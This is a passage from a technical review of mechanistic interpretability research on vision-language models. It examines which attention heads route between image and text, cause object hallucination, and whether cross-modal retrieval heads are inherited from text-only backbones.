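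Gupta, Gandhi and Tapaswi (2026), in *Attending to Multimodal Generation One Token at a Time*, provide some of the clearest evidence that difficulty choosing between image and text limits models' performance. They gave models an image and a caption that describe different spatial relations, such as a zebra facing towards or away from a person, and asked for both relations. LLaVA-OneVision-7B got both right 21.3% of the time. This rose to 49.8% when the researchers increased attention to the image as the model began writing the image's relation, and to the caption as it began writing the caption's relation. Increasing attention to the image throughout the answer instead lowered accuracy to 8.6%.

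When the researchers chose which source the model attended to, it could often report both relations. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which already attended to the right source at the right time, gained only 2.7 points. The experiment changed every head in every layer equally, so it doesn't identify any router heads.

### Conflict with what the model knows

An image can conflict with a model's knowledge from training as well as with text in the prompt. In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) showed five models photographs of objects in the wrong colour, such as a blue strawberry. They asked either what colour the pictured strawberry was or what colour strawberries usually are. On the second question, accuracy was above 90% with normal photographs but between 18% and 56% with recoloured ones, because the models often gave the colour in the photograph.

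The researchers patched heads between the two questions with the same image, and found 8 to 24 heads per model that moved the answer towards the other run's answer. Deleting these heads at the last prompt token changed 68 to 96% of correct "usually" answers, but only 0.8 to 7.5% of answers about the colour in the photograph. They conclude that models follow the image by default and need these heads to report stored knowledge.

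Another reading is that the heads carry the instruction in the word "usually". Without them, the model would treat both questions as asking about the photograph, which it can already answer. The researchers selected the heads by changing only the question between runs, which favours this reading. When they selected heads by changing only the image, deleting those heads changed up to 40.6% of answers about the photograph in one model, so reporting the image sometimes depends on a small group of heads too. Lietzow and colleagues propose crossing the two questions with normal and recoloured images to isolate the effect of the conflict.

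A few late heads seem to write the answer itself. Their outputs decode to the colour in the photograph in over 80% of examples, while most of the other selected heads rarely decode to either colour. The routing heads in Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-NeXT shift their attention away from the image when the question contains "usually". PaliGemma's routing heads attend mostly to the image for both questions, so their attention maps would give little sign that they affect the choice.

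### Heads behind hallucinated objects

When a model writes a longer description, its own earlier words can also lead it away from what the image shows. After mentioning a refrigerator and a sink, it may add an oven that isn't in the image because kitchens often contain one. Researchers call this error object hallucination.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models via Modular Attribution*, looked for the heads responsible in LLaVA-1.5-7B. They generated descriptions of 1,500 photographs and deleted each head's output in turn. A head's score is the average drop in the probability of hallucinated words minus the average drop for words that name real objects:

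$$I_h = \overline{\Delta P}_{\text{hallucinated}} - \overline{\Delta P}_{\text{real}}$$

If deleting a head lowers the probabilities of "oven" and "sink" by 0.02 each, subtracting one drop from the other gives the head a score of 0, because it supports object words in general. Intervening on the top 20 heads by this score reduced hallucinations about twice as much as intervening on the top 20 ranked without the subtraction.

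These hallucination heads are mostly in the middle and later layers. They put 4.75 times as much attention on text as on the image, while the lowest-scoring heads divide their attention more evenly. Yang and colleagues also found other heads that attend heavily to text but had no effect on hallucination, so heavy attention to text isn't enough to make a head contribute to it.

Cutting off the text attention of the top 20 hallucination heads whenever it exceeded 0.4 reduced the share of descriptions with at least one hallucinated object from 51.8% to 29.6%. Reducing the text attention of random heads had much less effect, and increasing the hallucination heads' attention to the image didn't help.

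They ran a second comparison by fine-tuning parts of the model.

| Part of LLaVA-1.5-7B fine-tuned | Descriptions with a hallucinated object |
|---|---|
| None | 51.8% |
| All parameters | 56.3% |
| 30 random heads | 54.4% |
| 30 hallucination heads | 35.0% |

This is good evidence that the choice of heads matters, although a random set matched by layer would be a stricter control. It is less clear how much the descriptions improved. A model can lower its hallucination rate by mentioning fewer objects. Yang and colleagues measured quality mainly by similarity to human captions and ratings from three people, neither of which directly counts the real objects a description leaves out.

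Sandhu, Senapati and Kammachi (2026) measured this trade-off in *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA*. They tested heads in the same model by deleting them, and selected the 32 whose removal most changed the probability of hallucinated words. They trained small adjustments to these heads on pairs of captions, one human and one hallucinated. As the model wrote, they also lowered the scores of object words whenever the 32 heads put less than 8% of their attention on the image.

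On 400 new photographs, the share of descriptions with a hallucinated object fell from 37% to 23%. Some of this improvement comes from saying less, since the average description fell from 61 words to 30 and the share of real objects mentioned fell from 78% to 70%.

The paper's tests with different length limits allow a fairer comparison. With a limit of 64 tokens, the original model wrote 50 words on average, and 28% of its descriptions contained a hallucinated object. With a limit of 128, the modified model wrote 44 words on average, and 21.5% of its descriptions contained one. The modification still reduces hallucination when descriptions are roughly equal in length, but the benefit is smaller.

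Sandhu and colleagues also trained the same adjustments on random heads matched by layer. After this training, 40% of descriptions of 200 other photographs contained a hallucinated object, about the same as without training, compared with 10% after training on the selected heads. This supports the choice of heads, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The same kind of adjustment to the selected heads gave 26.5% on the set of 400 photographs, too far from 10% to be explained by chance, and the control used only one random set.

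A model may hallucinate even when its heads attend to the image. *Devils in Middle Layers of Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) reports that heads in LLaVA-1.5-7B attend to several different objects when the model writes a hallucinated word, so the model may be misreading the image. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Causal Route Gating* (2026) separates each head's effect on a word into a part from the image and a part from text. In the typical hallucination it describes, the image part lowers the word's score while the text part raises it, so a head can attend to the image and still contribute to the error.

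### Blocking the image in the middle of an answer

Gupta and colleagues also tested what a model writes when it can't use the image for a particular word. Each prompt contained a photograph of a fruit and an unrelated maths puzzle. The model had to complete the sentence "The fruit in the image is" and then solve the puzzle.

Two interventions blocked attention to the image in every head and layer. The first stopped only the position producing the fruit's name from attending to the image. The second stopped every position after the image from doing so, which also cut off visual information that earlier text tokens might have passed on.

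| Fruit named correctly (%) | LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B | LLaVA-OneVision-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No blocking | 65.1 | 64.9 | 64.8 | 65.3 |
| Name's position blocked | 6.4 | 33.4 | 36.1 | 46.7 |
| All later positions blocked, at the name | 31.1 | 15.0 | 37.3 | 28.5 |
| All later positions blocked, before the name | 69.1 | 70.9 | 65.5 | 69.5 |

Without the image, LLaVA-OneVision-7B mostly named a common fruit. It wrote "banana" for 579 of 927 photographs, only 72 of which showed bananas. It was still correct 15% of the time, mainly because some of the photographs showed bananas or apples.

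Other models did not simply fall back on common words when visual evidence was missing. The smallest often took a word from the maths puzzle and wrote sentences such as "the fruit in the image is money". Qwen2.5-VL-7B often wrote that there was no fruit, or began with a wrong name and corrected it once it could attend to the image again.

The two larger models did worse when the researchers blocked all later positions than when they blocked only the name's position, so some visual information probably reached the name through other text tokens. Blocking the image before the name did not hurt performance, which suggests that these models can get the fruit's name from the image at the point where they need it.

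## Inherited text retrieval or a new cross-modal mechanism

Most vision-language models start out as text-only language models, which already contain heads that can find a relevant sentence in a long prompt. Training on images could lead these heads to retrieve information from images as well, or it could turn other heads into image retrieval heads. Most text retrieval heads still retrieve text after this training, but that doesn't show whether the image retrieval heads developed from them or from other heads.

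### Three explanations

One possibility is that multimodal training builds dedicated cross-modal heads. The heads that process images would then have done something else in the language backbone before that training, or nothing useful. They should overlap little with text retrieval heads, and masking them in the text-only backbone shouldn't harm text retrieval.

Alternatively, the model may inherit its retrieval heads from the backbone and use them on image tokens that have become similar to words. If the vector for a patch of fur resembles the vector for "dog", a head that can find "dog" in a sentence can also find that patch in a photograph, with no change to its weights. If so, the same heads should retrieve text before and after training on images, they should also retrieve from images, and image tokens should already be word-like in the layers where the heads read them.

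Most integration could also happen in the connector, in the feed-forward layers, or in a few intermediary tokens that collect information from the image and pass it to the text. If a single token does this, blocking it should reduce performance more than blocking the image tokens.

All three could be partly true of the same model. The binding heads in Qwen3-VL-8B compute a panel's address from both the question and the image, so heads do at least some of the integration in that task, whatever their origin.

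### Text retrieval heads before and after training on images

Li and colleagues ranked the heads of Qwen3-VL-8B and of Qwen3-8B, its text-only backbone. Because Qwen3-8B can't process images, they used 128 text examples from Natural Questions. Of the top 58 heads in Qwen3-VL-8B, 46 were also in the top 5% in Qwen3-8B. By chance we would expect an overlap of about 3, or about 12 if both sets lay in the same nine layers.

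This is strong evidence that text retrieval heads survive the addition of vision. But the paper's introduction makes the broader claim that multimodal retrieval heads are largely the same as the base models' retrieval heads. The comparison doesn't support that claim, because it ranks heads only by how they retrieve text.

A rough calculation puts the number of Qwen3-VL-8B's 58 image retrieval heads that began as text retrieval heads anywhere from 17 to 41. It assumes that 29 of the 58 are also text retrieval heads, in line with the average overlap across models, and that Natural Questions identifies the same text heads as the other tests. At most 12 of those 29 were not text retrieval heads in Qwen3-8B, so at least 17 were. The other 29 image heads could include up to 12 that were text retrieval heads in Qwen3-8B but then dropped out of the top 5%.

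Li and colleagues also found that 34 of 39 top heads in the instruction-tuned Gemma3-12B match those in the pretrained version. This comparison tests the effect of instruction tuning, not of adding vision. The overlap expected by chance is also higher, at about 12 heads.

### Models that share a backbone

Some vision-language models share a language backbone but have different vision encoders, connectors and instruction tuning. Park and colleagues found the visual retrieval heads in one such model and masked the heads with the same layer and head numbers in another with the same backbone. Magma-8B and LLaVA-NeXT-Llama3-8B, for example, both use Llama 3. In each model, masking 20 heads found in the other lowered box accuracy, from 68.8% to 0.0% in Magma and from 85.8% to 5.8% in LLaVA-NeXT.

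The zero is a little suspicious, because a model that misplaces boxes usually still hits the object sometimes. Masking may have stopped Magma from writing readable boxes, although it rarely did this to Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

The published lists of heads for two other pairs support the same conclusion without any masking. The last column gives the overlap expected if each model's heads were picked at random within their layers.

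| Models | Backbone | Top 20 heads in common | Expected by chance within layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | 15 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B | Qwen3-8B | 18 | 2.2 |

The heads within a layer have no natural order, so if two backbones had been trained separately from random weights, head 17 of one would have no particular relation to head 17 of the other. The matches therefore almost certainly come from the shared backbone, whose weights influence which heads attend to images.

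However, the matching lists and masking results don't show when those heads began to retrieve. Head 17 of layer 19 ranks first in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and sixth in InternVL3-8B. It may already have found described items in text before either model received an image. Or it may have had a different function that was easy to adapt, so both training runs adapted it. Either history would produce both results.

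Masking these heads in the text-only Qwen2.5-7B would help distinguish inherited text retrieval from a new cross-modal mechanism. If the heads already did retrieval there, masking them should hurt the model's ability to find a described item in text more than masking random heads from the same layers. Park and colleagues didn't test a text-only backbone.

*RECAP* (2026) leaves a similar ambiguity. It ranks heads by how much they contribute when a model returns its attention to the image, and reports rank correlations of at least 0.74 between independently trained checkpoints. The paper attributes this agreement to the architecture and the data. If the checkpoints started from the same pretrained weights, that could also explain the agreement.

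### The same heads with new behaviour

A head can change what it does without changing location. *Seen but Unsaid* gives an example from later training, in which models that could already process images learned to compare two of them better. In one version, the training could change any layer. The researchers then copied the comparison heads' attention weights at the second image's tokens from the trained model into the original one, changing nothing else.

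Copying the weights recovered 35%, 47% and 51% of the improvement in three training runs of Qwen3-VL-8B, and 21% to 30% in InternVL3.5-8B. It recovered hardly any when training had changed only other heads, or only the values. Unrestricted training therefore works partly by redirecting heads that already take part in the task. If the first round of multimodal training does the same, the distinction between inherited and new heads is partly artificial, because a head could have an inherited location and a newly learned attention pattern.

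Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning*, looked for changes in the backbone itself. They compared Llama 3.1 8B with LLaVA-MORE, a vision-language model built on it, using sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder approximates each residual-stream vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned dictionary. The researchers started from a dictionary for Llama 3.1 and trained it further on LLaVA-MORE's internal vectors from 50,000 questions about images. For each feature $f$, they measured how far its direction had turned:

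$$c_f = \cos\left(d_f^{\text{before}}, d_f^{\text{after}}\right)$$

A value of 1 means the direction stayed the same. They kept features that were active on visual input and had a $c_f$ in the lowest quarter. This left about 5% of all features. Some of these became more active on questions about position, and they used attribution patching, a gradient-based approximation of activation patching, to trace these spatial features to a small group of heads in the middle layers.

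A cutoff at the lowest quarter always selects a quarter of the features, even if none has turned very far, so the 5% doesn't measure how much the backbone changed. Some of the turning may also come from retraining the dictionary on a different kind of text. The heads drive features that multimodal training seems to have altered, but they could have had the same attention patterns in Llama 3.1.

### Whether image tokens become words

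*How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs* (2025) freezes both the vision encoder and the language model and trains only a linear connector between them, first on 595,000 image-caption pairs. Because the language model's attention heads cannot change, any visual information that reaches the answer has to pass through heads that formed without images. The connector therefore has to produce vectors that those heads can use.

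In other models, the backbone's layers can also bring image tokens closer to words. Neo, Ong and colleagues tested this in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* by applying the logit lens to the image tokens of LLaVA-1.5-7B. Across 170 photographs containing fairly large objects, 23.7% of the tokens on an object decoded to its name at each photograph's best layer, which was on average about the 26th of 33. In Qwen2-VL-2B, the figure was 6.5%, at about the 25th of 29 layers.

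It is surprising that image tokens decode to words at all, because LLaVA's training never requires it to predict a word at an image token. Choosing the best layer for each photograph raises the percentages somewhat compared with using a fixed layer, but counting only the object's name lowers them. Tokens on a patterned sweater, for example, decoded to fragments such as "swe" and "diam" (for "diamond"), which give more detail than the object's name.

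Later work found similar patterns but showed how much they depend on the decoder. In examples from *Encoded but Unused* (2026), image tokens covering a plate decode to nothing informative in the early layers and to "plate", "white" and "round" from the middle layers onward. *When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026) found that many image tokens in layers 26 to 28 of its model decode to punctuation and words such as "a" and "in". After the researchers removed a component common to text vectors, the same tokens decoded to words such as "bench" and "refrigerator".

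*LatentLens* compares image tokens with the vectors that words have in the middle of a sentence, rather than with the output vocabulary. For a patch where this method returns "couch", the logit lens may return "potato", which is a plausible next word but not what the patch shows. Image tokens are highly interpretable by this comparison, and their similarity to the nearest text vectors usually increases with depth.

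For heads to reuse their text retrieval on images, image tokens must resemble text tokens in the layers where the heads read them. The top two localization heads of LLaVA-1.5-7B are in layer 14, about 12 layers before the unembedding matrix decodes image tokens best. This is evidence against the simplest form of inheritance, but it isn't decisive, because the unembedding matrix normally receives last-layer vectors and may miss a resemblance that exists earlier. Naghashyar and colleagues provide some independent support for a late resemblance. When they retrained the text dictionary on image tokens, its directions rotated a lot in the shallow layers and much less in the later ones.

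A head also reads tokens through $W_K$ and $W_V$, not the unembedding matrix, so two vectors can decode to the same word but have different keys and values, or the reverse. Comparing $W_K x$ and $W_V x$ for a picture of a dog and the word "dog" in each retrieval head would be more informative. If the keys match but the values don't, the head could find the dog with its inherited matching rule and pass on something that later layers had to learn to interpret.

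### Intermediary tokens

In *The Narrow Gate*, Serra, Ortu and colleagues (2024) asked whether text tokens get information from the image directly or through a single token. They compared models trained on both images and text from the start (Chameleon and Emu3) with models built from pretrained language models (LLaVA-OneVision, Pixtral, Janus and VILA-U). Chameleon, Emu3, Janus and VILA-U can generate images as well as text. In all six models, a marker signals the end of the image.

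The researchers stopped all text tokens from attending either to this end-of-image token or to the image tokens before it. The table gives accuracy on VQAv2, a benchmark of questions about photographs, and CIDEr scores on MS-COCO, which measure similarity to human captions.

| Model and task | Nothing blocked | End-of-image token blocked | Image tokens blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon-7B, questions | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
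| Chameleon-7B, captions | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.27 |
| Emu3, questions | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Emu3, captions | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B, questions | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B, captions | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.01 |

The paper reports that blocking the end-of-image token did more damage than blocking all the image tokens together in both Chameleon and Emu3. The case is weaker for Emu3, where blocking the image tokens did more damage on VQAv2 questions.

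LLaVA-OneVision's score of zero probably reflects general disruption as well as missing visual information, since many VQAv2 questions are yes-or-no questions and a model that guessed would get some right.

Patching provides better evidence that the end-of-image token carries content. Serra and colleagues took the token's vector from the model's run on a photograph of one animal and copied it into the run on a photograph of another. When they patched at the best layer, the first animal's name became more likely than the second's in about 90% of cases in Chameleon and 75% in Emu3. The same patch had no measurable effect in LLaVA-OneVision.

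In Chameleon's middle and final layers, the last image token receives 66% to 86% of the attention from text tokens to the image, but its vector contains almost no information about the kind of animal shown. It behaves like an attention sink, so selecting a token by high attention alone would have picked the wrong one.

A model that uses an intermediary token still needs cross-modal heads to move information into and out of it, but the token changes which heads we should look for. A head at a text token that attends only to the end-of-image token would score zero on attention to the dog's region, though it might carry all of the model's information about the dog. Methods that rank heads by attention to an object's region could therefore miss the most important heads in Chameleon.

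It isn't clear which part of the design produces the gate. Serra and colleagues suggest that it comes from training from scratch, from generating images, and from an image encoder that captures local detail instead of the meaning of a scene. Janus and VILA-U generate images but have no gate, so image generation alone isn't enough. The other two factors occur together in Chameleon and Emu3, so the comparison can't separate their effects. The gate isn't permanent, since a model fine-tuned without access to the end-of-image token learned to pass information through other tokens and recovered most of its performance.

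Two further results from LLaVA-1.5 are evidence against intermediary tokens in models with a pretrained backbone. When Neo and colleagues blocked attention from the last row of image tokens to the rest of the image, the model answered their 100 questions exactly as well as before. Earlier researchers had suggested that such models summarise the image in that row. Neo and colleagues also replaced image tokens with an average vector. Replacing about 33 tokens on and around an object made 87% of correct answers wrong. Replacing the three or so tokens with the longest vectors, which some researchers think store information about the whole image, made only 3% wrong, not much more than replacing five random tokens did.

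PaliGemma 2 may be an exception. Ruiz (2025), in *Drilling Down into Multimodal Attention*, measured attention on 1,000 images with questions and found that text tokens attend at least as much to the marker at the start of the text as to all 256 image tokens. The marker itself attends broadly to the image. Ruiz suggests that it relays visual information to the text tokens, but notes that testing this would require an intervention. Start markers are also common attention sinks, so the text tokens may get very little information from it.

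The feed-forward layers are the least tested part of this explanation. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a complete account of retrieval would have to include these layers and the heads they didn't select. Masking an important head can't rule out a role for the feed-forward layers, because the head may only deliver information that one of these layers then combines.

### Heads that form from scratch

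In *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained small models from random weights to see whether cross-modal heads can form without a text-trained backbone. Their main data were transcripts of conversations with young children, with notes describing the scene. They gave every word two unrelated tokens, one for the scene and one for speech. At the start of training, the scene token for "book" is no closer to the speech token for "book" than to any other word's, so the model has to learn the connection.

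A test prompt might describe someone asking for a new book and then continue with the speech "I love this". The researchers measured how much the matching scene raises the probability of the spoken word, compared with a scene containing another object:

$$G = \mathbb{E}\big[\log P(\text{book}_{\text{speech}} \mid \text{book}_{\text{scene}}) - \log P(\text{book}_{\text{speech}} \mid \text{toy}_{\text{scene}})\big]$$

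If the matching scene raises the probability from 0.05 to 0.20, $G$ is $\log 4$, or about 1.39. They averaged $G$ over 100 nouns, with 10 contexts for each noun and the other 99 nouns as mismatches, and repeated the training with five random seeds.

The trained transformers had a positive $G$, which co-occurrence of the two tokens couldn't fully explain. The connection was concentrated in the middle layers, where some heads moved information from the object in the scene to the position predicting the spoken word. Wu and colleagues call these aggregate heads. In one example about a horse, only head 8 of layer 7 met their definition.

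The pattern also appeared when photographs replaced the written scenes and dialogue about the photographs replaced the speech. The vision encoder had trained only on images, so it couldn't have supplied a ready-made link to words. Mamba-2, which has no softmax attention heads, also learned the connection, but the LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, did not. Attention heads are therefore not the only way to link words to what they refer to.

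These results show that training can create cross-modal heads without earlier retrieval heads to build on. They don't show that this happens in LLaVA or Qwen3-VL, which already have retrieval heads that may be easier to adapt. The main experiment also uses words for both the scene and the speech, so the resulting heads could equally be described as text retrieval heads that have learned to match different tokens.

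### Predictions and findings

The table compares the predictions with the evidence. Inheritance has the most support, but mainly for where heads are located and how they retrieve text.

| Explanation | Prediction | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited heads | Text retrieval heads stay in place when the model learns to use images | 46 of 58 do in Qwen3-VL-8B (Li and colleagues) |
| Inherited heads | Heads that read images already retrieved text in the backbone | Open: models with the same backbone share these heads, but the text-only backbone is untested (Park and colleagues) |
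| Inherited heads | Image tokens resemble words where heads read them | Partly: the resemblance grows with depth and may peak after many heads have read the image (Neo and colleagues) |
| Dedicated heads | Text and image retrieval use different heads | Partly: about half of the top heads are the same |
| Dedicated heads | Training on images changes how heads attend | Yes for comparing two images, in models that could already use images (*Seen but Unsaid*) |
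| Dedicated heads | Cross-modal heads can form without earlier text retrieval heads | Yes in small models trained from scratch (Wu and colleagues) |
| Integration elsewhere | Blocking one intermediary token does more damage than blocking the image | Yes in Chameleon, mixed in Emu3, no in four models with pretrained backbones (Serra and colleagues) |
| Integration elsewhere | Feed-forward layers or the connector do most of the combining | Open: binding heads do some of it in one task, but there is no direct comparison |
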